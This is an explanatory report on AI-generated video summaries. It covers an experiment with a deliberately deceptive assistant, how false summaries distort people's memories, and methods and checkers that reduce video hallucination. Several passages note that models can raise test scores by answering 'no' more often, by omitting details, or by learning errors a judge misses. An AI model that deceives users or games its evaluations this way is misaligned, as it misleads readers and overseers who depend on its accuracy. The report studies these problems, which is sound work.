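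Some people became suspicious when the assistant turned deceptive. With short videos, the share of questions for which people asked the assistant and then watched the segment rose from 9% to 16%. With longer videos, it rose from 11% to 14%, about the same as in the first round. Long videos take more effort to check, so an assistant is most useful for them, but people are also least likely to catch its mistakes there.

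The participants were paid online workers who had little at stake and good reason to finish quickly. Someone looking up the dose of a medicine might check the video more often. The experiment also used only 18 videos, all about news or history. Participants had to ask for each answer, so the setup resembles Ask YouTube more than a summary that appears automatically under a post.

### How often can an assistant be wrong and still help?

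Møller's figures allow a rough estimate of the error rate at which the benefit of correct answers equals the cost of wrong ones. Let *G* be the gain in people's accuracy if the assistant is always right, and *L* the loss if it is always wrong, both in percentage points. If a share *e* of its answers is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

(1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*,

which is zero when *e* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

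For longer videos, the helpful assistant in the experiment was right about 90% of the time and the deceptive one about 10%. For short videos, the figures were about 95% and about 8%. The estimates below extend the results in a straight line to assistants that are always right or always wrong.

| Who has the assistant | Gain if always right (*G*) | Loss if always wrong (*L*) | Break-even error rate |
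|---|---|---|---|
| People who skip the segment, longer videos | 43 points | 41 points | 51% |
| People who skip the segment, short videos | 31 points | 35 points | 47% |
| Everyone, longer videos | 18 points | 41 points | 30% |
| Everyone, short videos | 9 points | 31 points | 22% |

For people who would never watch the segment, the assistant helps if it is right about half the time, because they got about half of the answers right without it.

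But an assistant also makes people watch less. For the longer videos, participants watched the relevant segment for 72% of questions when they had no AI and only 38% when they had the helpful one. For the short videos, the share fell from 79% to 54%. The rows for everyone include this change, and they compare whole randomly assigned groups, so differences between people who chose to watch and people who chose to skip don't bias the result. On this comparison, an assistant has to be right at least 70% to 78% of the time to leave people better informed.

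Current systems probably meet that standard on straightforward questions. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit of Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims lacked support in the cited video, which is below every break-even rate in the table. The calculation also omits the time the assistant saved people, about 10% with short videos and 25% with longer ones.

The weakest assumption is that one wrong answer does as much harm as one right answer does good. That may be fair for a question about the Olympics. But if misleading somebody about a medicine is five times as bad as informing them is good, *L* counts five times, and the break-even rates for everyone fall to about 8% for longer videos and 5% for short ones. Both figures are within the range the audit found, so an assistant could be worth having for sports trivia and harmful for medical advice at the same error rate.

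People might trust an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time less than one that had just given them two rounds of good answers, but the straight line assumes equal trust. Anyone who caught a few errors would probably start checking, and the assistant could then be wrong more often before it did net harm.

The effect of natural errors on the estimate is harder to predict. Some are easier to spot than the false answers Møller's team designed to be believable; nobody who watched Charli D'Amelio's video would accept that it showed blueberries. But natural errors may be concentrated in questions that people find hard, such as how often something happened in a fast clip, and viewers would be less likely to notice those. Without an experiment on natural errors, there is no good reason to adjust the break-even rate in either direction.

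### Twenty summaries of a car crash

The calculation covers false answers, but a summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, 2026) tested this before they studied memory. They asked two models to summarise two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The clips differ mainly in the sign at the junction, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign, the American equivalent of "give way", in the other.

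ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every clip five times, following a prompt that asked for at least 300 words of factual, neutral text without speculation. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) reports that the summaries left out, on average, 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers had listed as central to the event. Twelve of the 20 summaries also added things that weren't there, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road, which is worse than an omission because it implies that no collision could have happened.

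These figures are weak evidence of how often AI summaries fail in general, because they come from one prompt and two almost identical clips, and half of the summaries came from a small, cheap model. A 300-word minimum for a 25-second clip also encourages padding, which may explain some of the additions, but not why a model would write 300 words about a traffic scene and leave out the accident.

The models probably received some evidence of an accident but failed to infer one from it, though the study didn't test this. Frame sampling may have contributed, since the impact could have fallen between two frames. But the pedestrian then lies on the ground, gets up and meets the driver, which takes long enough to appear in several frames.

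The summary clearly harms people who read it instead of watching, because they never learn that there was a crash. It is harder to say how an error affects someone who has already watched the clip.

### The misinformation effect

People can misremember an event because of something they heard or read afterwards. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and much of the early evidence for it comes from the American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus.

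In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit" or "contacted". A week later, the "smashed" group was more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none.

In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns studied a situation closer to that of false summaries. They showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, then gave some of them misleading information about whether the sign there was a stop sign or a yield sign. Across five experiments and a pilot with 1,242 participants, as SmarterArticles recounts, the misleading information made people less accurate on later tests. The effect was larger when people received the information just before the test than when they received it right after the slides.

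Researchers have since tested the same idea with AI as the source of the false information. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes a study in which people watched footage of an armed robbery and then answered a chatbot's questions. The chatbot could alter their testimony by asking leading questions.

### Stop sign or yield sign

In their own memory experiment, Sim and colleagues replaced the misleading question with a misleading summary. Adults in the United States watched one of the two accident clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-option questions about the original clip. The key question was which sign they had seen.

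The researchers edited one of ChatGPT's better summaries so that it named either the right sign or the wrong one. They told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a professional transcriber had. Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian-language article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* that 360 people began the experiment and that the main analysis covered 328.

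| Summary | People who identified the sign correctly |
|---|---|
| Named the right sign | 83.6% |
| Named the wrong sign | 44.8% |
| Named the wrong sign, and people believed an AI wrote it | 46.3% |
| Named the wrong sign, and people believed a person wrote it | 43.4% |

People who read the misleading summary scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions, so they hadn't forgotten the whole clip.

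Telling people that AI wrote the summary made no detectable difference, and neither did their trust in AI or how often they used chatbots. The study was too small to rule out a benefit from such a notice. If the groups were equal in size, about 80 people read each version of the misleading summary, and the result would be compatible with a true benefit of up to about 18 points. A large benefit is unlikely in this situation. A later section covers other tests of warnings.

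### Did the summary change what people remembered?

The 39-point gap may overstate the harm done by the wrong summary, because the experiment compared people who read it with people who read an accurate one, not with people who read no summary. Some people in the accurate group had probably forgotten the sign and got the answer from the summary. If, for example, 70% would have remembered the sign without a summary, the wrong summary lowered accuracy by 25 points and the accurate one raised it by 14.

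It is also unclear how many memories the summary altered. A wrong summary can "overwrite" what somebody saw, according to SmarterArticles, but a person who never noticed the sign, or had forgotten it by the next day, might reasonably trust the summary and choose the sign it named. Both kinds of people give the same wrong answer on a two-choice test.

The distinction affects what might help. People who are only deferring to the summary could trust it less if something prompted them to. People whose memory has changed have no reason to doubt that memory and would have to watch the clip again, which participants couldn't do.

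A viewer on TikTok or YouTube can replay the video, and usually reads the summary within seconds of watching it, not a day or two later. Both differences should make the effect smaller. Consistent with this, Loftus found that false information misled people less when they received it straight after the event than when they received it just before the test. The experiment is a better model of someone who watches a live stream and reads a recap the next day, or of a reviewer who checks a summary from memory.

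The type of error matters too. A road sign is a background detail that many people would barely notice, so misleading them about it is probably much easier than convincing them that the car never hit anyone.

SmarterArticles argues that the planted error is only a minor limitation, because the 20 summaries showed that models routinely make errors of this kind. Those summaries did get details wrong, but their most striking failure was leaving out the collision, and the memory experiment didn't test omissions. The experiment's summaries didn't mention whether it was day or night, yet 96.6% of participants correctly remembered that it was day, according to Khusainov. This suggests that people don't necessarily forget something because a summary leaves it out, although daylight is easy to remember or guess.

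If that holds for more important details, someone who watched the crash would probably still remember it after reading one of the 19 summaries that left it out.

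## Can models be made to hallucinate less about video?

Models can be made to hallucinate less on tests, but there is little evidence for video summaries. Developers can change how a model chooses words, adjust signals inside it, or train it further. Each approach has raised scores on hallucination tests, often by two to six percentage points. Most of these results come from small open models answering yes-or-no questions. A model can score higher on such questions by answering "no" more often, and it can make fewer errors in captions by leaving things out.

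### Comparing the video with a worse copy

To choose the next word, a model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. A high score may come from the video or from the model's prior. Contrastive decoding tries to separate the two by also running the model on a deliberately degraded copy of the video. If a word scores almost as well with the degraded copy, its score probably comes from the prior. The new score for each word is

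(1 + *a*) × score with the video − *a* × score with the degraded copy,

where *a* sets the strength of the correction. Log-probabilities give the same result as raw scores, because for each version of the video the two differ by the same amount for every word.

Suppose a clip shows a man sitting in a kitchen, and the model has to complete "The man is". With *a* = 1, the scores might be:

| Word | With the video | With the degraded copy | New score |
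|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 |
| sitting | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.6 = 3.0 |

Without the correction, the model scores "cooking" higher than "sitting". Degrading the video lowers the score for "cooking" only slightly but lowers the score for "sitting" by 1.2 points, so the correction puts "sitting" ahead. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "sitting" would rise from 45% to 71%.

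The subtraction can also give absurd words high scores. If "yodelling" scored −3 with the video and −10 with the degraded copy, its new score would be 4, the highest of the three. Developers therefore usually exclude any word whose probability with the real video is below some fraction, often a tenth, of the most likely word's. This plausibility constraint removes "yodelling", which has less than a hundredth of the probability of "cooking".

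The formula favours words that depend on the details of the video, whether or not those words are true. If the man really were cooking, the same scores would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Contrastive decoding also can't recover an event that happened between two sampled frames, because neither copy contains it.

### Hiding the order of events

*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced temporal contrastive decoding (TCD), in which the degraded copy has fewer frames. The test on LLaVA-NeXT-Video used 32 frames for the real video and eight for the copy, which kept most of the objects but lost much of the movement. The model's accuracy on the paper's yes-or-no questions rose from 64.8% to 67.5%. Two other open models, VILA and VideoChat2, gained 3.2 and 2.0 points.

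The correction's effect depends on its settings. Accuracy improved as *a* rose from 0.25 to 0.5, but fell sharply at 1.0, the strength used in the kitchen example. When the copy had only one frame, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy was 64.3%, slightly worse than with no correction, perhaps because a single frame loses objects as well as movement.

*SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the frames but blurs the differences between them by mixing each frame's features with the average for the whole video at each layer of the visual encoder. Each frame still shows roughly the same objects, but the model can no longer easily tell which frame came first. The method also makes a copy of the video with visual noise to expose errors about objects.

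For each word, SEASON sets how much of each degraded copy to subtract by measuring how far the model's attention shifts between frames when that copy replaces the real video. If blurring time shifts attention three times as much as adding noise does, the time-blurred copy makes up 75% of the subtraction. In the paper's examples, words such as "first" mostly get the correction for time, while words such as "butter" mostly get the correction for objects.

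SEASON raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on VidHalluc from 73.4% to 78.7%. Accuracy rose most on questions about the order of two actions, from 59.0% to 77.7%. The much larger LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained two points overall. But all four models did 1.4 to 3.4 points worse with SEASON on a VidHalluc task scored partly on a written description.

### Does the contrast itself help?

Research on still images gives reason to doubt that contrastive decoding helps. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, had three open models describe photos. When LLaVA-1.5 drew its words at random according to their probabilities, 57.4% of its captions named an object that wasn't there. With contrastive decoding, using a noisy copy of the photo, the figure was 57.2%. Always taking the top-scoring word, known as greedy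 decoding, lowered it to 50.0%. Neither of the contrastive methods in this caption test beat greedy decoding on any of the three models.

The plausibility constraint may explain many of the gains other researchers have reported. It removes unlikely words, so random sampling becomes more like greedy decoding. With the constraint and no contrast, the figure for LLaVA-1.5 was 53.4%. When Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, the figure was 51.4%, better than with the real contrast.

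*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that the noisy-copy method made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often to yes-or-no questions. This raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on questions where it had said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% where it already said "yes" too often. Telling the model to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

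These studies don't settle the matter for video. Zhang and colleagues' gains could come from a shift between "yes" and "no" answers, though not from a change in how the model draws words, since they used greedy decoding both with and without TCD.

Later comparisons by Wu and colleagues, by Liu and colleagues, and in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* are consistent with such a shift. TCD raised EventHallusion scores in ten of 11 comparisons and left one unchanged, but it lowered VideoHallucer scores in seven of the nine comparisons that used paired questions. The shift could explain both results, because "no" is the right answer to more than half of EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions, while each VideoHallucer pair requires one "yes" and one "no". TCD may also suit EventHallusion because its inventors designed that test, and all three papers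 present rival methods. Publishing how often each model answers "yes" with and without TCD would help settle the question.

### Changing signals inside the model

Other methods change the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Most are faster because they don't need a second run on a degraded copy.

Feature reweighting changes the numbers that describe the frames. One such method, DINO-HEAL, uses a separate vision model to find the most prominent parts of each frame and strengthens the features for those parts. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 7.0 points for Video-LLaVA. Wu and colleagues, who had to rebuild the method from its description, tested it on three newer models and found that it changed average VidHalluc scores by at most about 0.2 points.

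Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations*, trained a small network, ViSSRes, to correct the video features while leaving the main model unchanged. The training has two goals: to make features easy to follow from frame to frame and back, and to make the right answer more likely. With only the first goal, Video-LLaVA's accuracy on EventHallusion fell to zero in one setting, apparently because the language model could no longer interpret the features. With both goals, they report a 40.7% lower hallucination rate for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on the same test.

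Researchers can also adjust a model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside it. The TAAE method compares the activations for a full video with those for a version with fewer frames. It then strengthens the difference while the model answers, so that the extra frames have more influence. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL. *SPOD* (2026) instead uses differences between the model's internal representations of frames, and needs only one run of the model.

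### When one frame gets most of the attention

Some models give most of their attention to the frame in one fixed position, whatever it shows (see the section on causes). Liu and colleagues call this the anchor frame. Their remedy, decoder-side temporal rebalancing (DTR), raises the attention scores of all frames in the model's later layers and gives the most neglected frames an extra boost. It increased accuracy on EventHallusion by 3.7 to 10.3 points in four open models.

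A test on Video-LLaVA separated the two parts of the remedy, using VideoHallucer questions about objects, relations and time.

| Change to attention | Attention on the anchor frame | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 21.3% |
| Same boost for every frame | 56% | 37.6% |
| Extra boost for neglected frames only | 49% | 28.6% |
| Both | 14% to 20% | 43.2% |

The last row has a range because two figures in the paper are inconsistent. Boosting every frame produced 16 of the 22 points gained, although the anchor frame still received more than half of the attention. Boosting only the neglected frames spread attention more evenly but helped much less. Much of DTR's benefit therefore seems to come from giving the whole video more weight, not from ending one frame's dominance.

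Making a model pay more attention to the video doesn't always help. In *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, the researchers altered the video's features so that Video-LLaVA paid more attention to them, and its VideoHallucer score fell from 27.9% to 25.8%. They suggest the extra attention went to irrelevant parts of the picture. Their method, ARP-CD, alters the features to reduce attention to the video and uses the result as the degraded copy in contrastive decoding, which raised the score to 32.0%.

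### Training on pairs of descriptions

Preference optimisation changes the model itself. Developers collect pairs of descriptions of the same video, one faithful and one unfaithful, and train the model to prefer the faithful one. The standard version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

−log σ(β × [(log *p*(faithful) − log *p*₀(faithful)) − (log *p*(unfaithful) − log *p*₀(unfaithful))])

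- *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole description, given the video and the instruction.
- *p*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before training. Subtracting its logarithm means that only changes count, so a sentence gets no credit for having been likely already.
- The difference between the two inner brackets shows how much more the faithful description has gained than the unfaithful one.
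- β sets how strongly a given difference affects the loss. A smaller β generally lets the model move further from the frozen copy.
- σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and −log turns that value into a penalty. The penalty is close to zero when the faithful description has gained far more, and large when the unfaithful one has.

In the football clip, the ball hits the post. Suppose training raises the log-probability of "The ball hits the post" from −12 to −11 and lowers that of "The striker scores" from −10 to −13. The changes are +1 and −3, so the difference is 4. With β = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.51.

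The penalty would be the same if the two log-probabilities fell to −14 and −16, because the difference between the changes would still be 4. DPO can therefore make the faithful description less likely, as long as the unfaithful one's log-probability falls further. The model may then write a description that wasn't in the training pair and could contain a new error.

In preference optimisation, what a model learns depends on the pairs of good and bad examples. To reduce mixed-up events, ELV-Halluc used bad examples that were unfaithful captions with details from another part of the same video. Huang and colleagues' survey reports that this lowered the measure of such errors by 27.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. PaMi-VDPO uses mismatched videos as the bad examples, and the survey lists a gain of 5.9 points for LLaVA-OneVision. The largest gain it lists for preference optimisation is 36.5 points, for VistaDPO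 on the older Video-LLaVA.

Wu and colleagues report much weaker results for two other preference-trained versions of LLaVA-Video-7B. The original scored 63.6% on EventHallusion, and the trained versions scored 63.3% and 68.0%. Both trained versions gained less than one point on VidHalluc.

### Reinforcement learning on surprising videos

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong,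 the rewards are equal and the model has no difference to learn from.

Counter-intuitive videos are useful for this because a model that relies on what usually happens gets them wrong. In the watermelon video from the first section, such a model answers that the melon breaks and receives no reward. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL after GRPO training on synthetic videos of this kind. Training on too many surprising videos could bias a model against ordinary outcomes, so it would make sense to include videos in which the melon does break.

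A related method, ArrowRL, rewards a model for interpreting a video differently when it runs backwards. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's EventHallusion score from 63.3% to 69.0% but slightly lowered its VidHalluc average.

### Rewarding whole captions

Several teams in 2026 applied reinforcement learning to free-form captions, which are closer to summaries. The reward is hard to design because a short, vague caption contains few errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), whose tests include several for still images, found that rewarding captions with one overall score reduced hallucinations partly by making the captions leave things out. Rewarding individual claims gave more control over the balance between errors and missing facts.

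Other rewards count omissions directly. In *VCap* (2026), a second model compares each caption with a reference description and checks the differences against the video. A missing fact counts against the caption only if the video supports it. The second model also checks a randomly chosen segment, because an overall check can miss brief events.

*MVRCap* (2026) has a second model answer questions using only the caption, so leaving out a fact can lower the score. Its reward also penalises invented objects, wrong actions, wrong order and padding. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives partial credit for true claims that the reference lacks. It reports that training Qwen3-VL this way produced more detailed and more faithful captions than ordinary training on example captions did.

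This is the most relevant approach for platforms, but rewarding full coverage has the same drawback for short summaries as ARGUS's omission score. A platform would therefore have to weight omissions by importance. It would also need a reliable judge, because a model can learn to make errors that the judge misses.

### Why the reported gains can't be ranked

The table shows examples from each family. The figures in points come from Huang and colleagues' survey, which uses each method's main test without naming it.

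| Method | What it changes | Model | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCD | Word choice | VILA | EventHallusion, yes-or-no questions | 63.3% to 66.5% |
| SEASON | Word choice | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VidHalluc | 73.4% to 78.7% |
| ARP-CD | Word choice | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EventHallusion, including descriptions | 49.2% to 52.3% |
| DINO-HEAL | Internal signals | Video-LLaVA | Main test | +7.0 points |
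| TAAE | Internal signals | Qwen2.5-VL | Main test | +4.4 points |
| ViSSRes | Internal signals | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | EventHallusion | 40.7% lower hallucination rate |
| DTR | Internal signals | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EventHallusion, yes-or-no questions | 68.2% to 73.8% |
| PaMi-VDPO | The model, by preference optimisation | LLaVA-OneVision | Main test | +5.9 points |
| VistaDPO | The model, by preference optimisation | Video-LLaVA | Main test | +36.5 points |
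| GRPO on synthetic videos | The model, by reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-VL | Main test | +4.7 points |

Papers report different scores for the same model even before any correction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.3% on EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions in Wu and colleagues' tests and 68.2% in Liu and colleagues', although both teams gave it eight frames. That gap is about as large as most of the gains from correction. Video-LLaVA's uncorrected score on VideoHallucer was 16.9% in one paper and 27.9% in another.

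The gains also measure different things. A 40% cut in a hallucination rate of 35% would be a gain of 14 points, not 40. The survey's figure for SEASON, 5.7 points, matches an average across two hallucination tasks and two general tests of temporal understanding. Wu and colleagues chose SEASON's settings separately for each benchmark, so its results may be better than they would be on new videos. Weak models have more room to improve, which may partly explain Video-LLaVA's gain of 36.5 points.

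### Learning to say "no"

DTR's results on Video-LLaVA show that a higher score can be misleading. On EventHallusion, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 52.6% for videos of rare events and from 41.2% to 77.5% for misleading questions, but fell from 58.0% to 46.6% for videos that mix common and rare events. The right answer is always "no" in the two groups where accuracy rose. The group where it fell also includes questions about whether anything unexpected happened, and the right answer to those is "yes". The model may therefore have improved partly by saying "no" more often.

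Its paired VideoHallucer score also rose, from 16.9% to 31.8%. Always answering "no" would score zero on this measure, but random guessing would score 25%, so more than half of the gain only brought the model up to chance. For the two Qwen models, Liu and colleagues report results only for the VideoHallucer questions whose correct answer is "no", on which always answering "no" would score 100%.

Yes-or-no scores are also a poor guide to how accurately a model describes a video in free-form text. GPT-4o's 91.9% on EventHallusion, cited earlier, covers only yes-or-no questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the videos, only 48.0% of its descriptions matched the event. VILA scored 63.3% on the questions and 18.5% on the descriptions. A description also fails if it leaves out the event, so not every failure is a hallucination.

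In one example from the *SEASON* paper, the correction fixes an error but introduces an omission. In the video, a flower wilts and then an eye opens. The uncorrected model wrote that both happened at once. With SEASON, it got the order right but described the flower as "in full bloom" and never mentioned the wilting.

### Cost, delay and access

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review mostly of text models, compares methods by the access they need. Some need only a text interface, while others need the scores for each word or the model's internal states. Nearly all the methods above need more than a text interface. The delays below come from tests with mostly short answers and vary with the software and hardware.

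| Method | Access needed | Training needed | Time per answer, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCD | Word scores | None | 1.1 to 2.3 times |
| SEASON | Word scores, video features and attention | None | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| ARP-CD | Word scores, attention and gradients | None | 3.8 to 6.3 times |
| DINO-HEAL | Video features | None | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
| DTR | Attention | None | 1.1 times |
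| ViSSRes | Video features | A small added network | Almost unchanged |
| Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | The whole model | The model itself | Unchanged for answers of the same length |

A company that runs its own model can use any of these methods. For a platform that summarises millions of videos, training may well be cheaper in the long run than contrastive decoding, because the platform pays for training once but would pay for contrastive decoding's extra run on every video. A smaller company that rents a model through a text interface can use almost none of these methods.

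This evidence largely lacks results for leading commercial models. The decoding and attention papers above tested their methods on open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues' survey lists one method for a commercial model, PEP-MEK, which has the model answer, explain its evidence and then answer again. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.1 points, but on questions about emotions rather than summaries.

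Sending more frames is another option that needs no access to the model's internals. In the tests of brief events described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with five frames per second than with one. The higher rate uses about five times as many visual tokens, and the result doesn't show whether whole summaries would improve as much. But the extra frames give the model evidence it would otherwise lack, which adjusting its word scores can't do.

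## Can a second model or a person catch the errors?

A second model can catch most of the errors in AI-written text about videos, and people can then reject many of its false alarms. In one large check, a model flagged an estimated 85% of the videos with faulty descriptions, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong. Having people check every summary would take far longer, and they would still miss some errors, especially omissions and false details that sound plausible.

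### Checking a summary claim by claim

In a claim-by-claim check, software splits the summary into claims, finds the moment in the video or line in the transcript that could confirm each one, and checks whether it does. It then keeps, corrects or deletes the claim, or sends it to a person.

Suppose a summary of the cooking clip from the first section reads, "A woman fries an onion and cracks two eggs. She says three eggs is plenty, then folds the omelette."

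| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman fries an onion | Frames of the pan | Supported | Keep |
| She cracks two eggs | Frames of the bowl, which show a man | Contradicted | Change "she" to "a man" |
| She says three eggs is plenty | The words are in the transcript, but the speaker is off camera | Unclear | Send to a person |
| She folds the omelette | None | Unsupported | Delete |

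Splitting the text into separate claims helps because a single false detail is easy to miss among correct ones, according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which covers only text. In the paper, a model copies the claims word for word, because a paraphrase might correct an error and lead the checker to approve a sentence that isn't in the summary. But some claims need a little rewording, because "She cracks two eggs" doesn't identify "she" when checked on its own.

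Claims also need to be narrow. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* prompts for one observable property per claim, so that a wrong colour doesn't cause a correctly described action to be marked wrong.

This step misses some claims. In *OmniHallu* (2026), the claims GPT-4.1 listed covered 92% of those that people had listed for 300 samples. The checker never receives the other 8%, so any errors in them stay in the text.

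The *OmniHallu* system finds evidence for claims about video by turning each claim into a question and extracting frames that could answer it. Human annotators for *VidOmni-Bench* (2026) marked the shortest stretch of video needed to check each sentence. A link to that stretch would save a human reviewer from searching the whole video. A second model should get more frames from the stretch than the first model did, since otherwise both may miss the same brief event.

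*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes the last step for photos, in which a model judges each claim true or false and a language model then rewrites the caption without the rejected claims. Deleting a claim is safer than correcting it, because a correction is a new claim that could also be wrong. Either way, software should check the revised text again.

### How reliable is the checker?

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) tested 15 systems as checkers. The benchmark pairs a true statement about a video with a false version that changes one detail. A system must accept the true statement and reject the false one, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

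Gemini 3 Flash judged 83.6% of the pairs correctly, and the open model Qwen3.6-27B judged 81.0% correctly. FIFA, the best of four purpose-built detectors, got only 34.6% right. Two of the other detectors, which score how similar a text is to the frames, got about 7%, probably because changing one detail barely affects the score.

The separate results for true and false statements show how each checker would affect a platform's summaries. Suppose the summaries contain 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and software deletes every claim the checker rejects.

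| Checker | False claims deleted, of 50 | True claims deleted, of 950 | Remaining claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 17 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 43 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 156 | 0.5% |
| FIFA | 44 | 530 | 1.3% |

GPT-5 catches four more false claims than Gemini but deletes 139 more true ones. FIFA catches about as many false claims as the others but would delete more than half of the true ones. FIFA splits a text into facts and checks them with other models, so a mistake at either stage can produce a wrong verdict.

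These estimates are probably optimistic, because the false statements in the benchmark were deliberate edits. Real errors in a summary come from a model, and a similar model may make the same mistake when checking them. For this reason, TikTok avoids using a second model to label sexually suggestive videos. A checker from another developer may help, but models from different developers also share weaknesses. On captions, Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged only 56% of the pairs about actions, and GPT-5 only 36% of those about camera movement. Chen and colleagues found that most of the systems did worse on actions, order and camera movement than on objects and their properties.

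### Marking the exact words

A checker can also mark only the incorrect words in a sentence. In the drumming caption from the first section, it would mark "man" and "in the school". An editor could then replace the first and delete the second.

Nakada and colleagues had annotators mark the wrong words in each caption, then make the smallest change that would fix it. They also trained models to do the marking. To make the training data, they took 10,000 captions that matched their videos well and had a language model insert errors.

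VideoLLaMA3, the best of the trained models, found only 34.3% of the wrong tokens in 500 captions, and 68.6% of the tokens it marked were actually wrong. It marked 30.1% of the wrong passages exactly, and its marks overlapped with 45.6%. Before this training, it had found just 1.6% of the wrong tokens, yet its accuracy was 78.5% because most words in a caption are right.

The models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better. The test also doesn't measure how often a model would mark words in a fully correct caption, because every caption in it contained an error.

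Training VideoLLaMA3 on 500 captions in which people had marked errors worked about as well as training it on 5,000 captions with inserted errors. A platform that lets posters correct their summaries could collect such human-marked examples cheaply.

### A two-stage check of 3,600 videos

In *MELON*, Hur, Song and colleagues (2026) combined a model with human reviewers while building a dataset for video search. A language model had condensed existing annotations of long videos into three to five event descriptions per video. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the descriptions of 3,600 test videos and flagged 617 videos (17%) as possibly having an inaccurate description.

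Three annotators reviewed every flagged video. All three upheld the flag for 434 videos, and two of the three did so for another 59. They rejected the other 124 flags, 98 of them unanimously. About 80% of the flags were therefore right.

The researchers also had people check 100 of the 2,983 videos that the model had not flagged, and 97 had no errors. Hur and colleagues conclude that the model has high recall, but recall is the share of faulty videos that the model finds, and this check measured the share of unflagged videos that were clean. A model that flagged nothing would score about 84% on that measure, because most of the videos had no errors.

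The same figures give an estimate of recall. If 3% of the unflagged videos were faulty, the model missed about 89. The annotators upheld 493 of its flags, so recall would be 493 ÷ (493 + 89), or 85%. If all 617 flags had been right, it would be 617 ÷ (617 + 89), or 87%.

That estimate is uncertain because it depends on three faulty videos in a sample of 100. The true rate among unflagged videos could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put recall between 66% and 96%. Checking a few hundred more unflagged videos would have narrowed this range considerably.

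Assuming the annotators fixed every error they confirmed, the procedure still cut the share of videos with a faulty description from about 16% to 2.5%, and people reviewed only one video in six. The result may not apply to social media summaries, because the videos averaged 12 minutes and the descriptions covered only their main events.

### Posters, moderators and viewers

The person who posted a video often knows things that no other reviewer can, such as who appears in it or whether a remark was a joke. Shiny Catherine would have immediately rejected the summary about murdered children. Posters also don't need to watch the video again, and the platform doesn't have to pay them.

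But posters have their own interests, and somebody selling a diet plan might approve a summary that exaggerates its results. Posters may also approve a claim because they know it is true, even though the video doesn't support it. The cook who bought her cheese in Parma might not notice that she never says so in her clip.

Platforms can let posters approve AI-generated text before anyone else reads it. In August 2026, TikTok introduced a live-stream tool that works roughly this way, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok Live adds AI-generated intros*. A host taps a button to generate a summary of who they are and what the broadcast is about, and can then share it with viewers. Hutchinson said it was unclear how accurate these intros would be or how the tool produces them. They are easier to check than a summary of a finished video because they are short and about the host.

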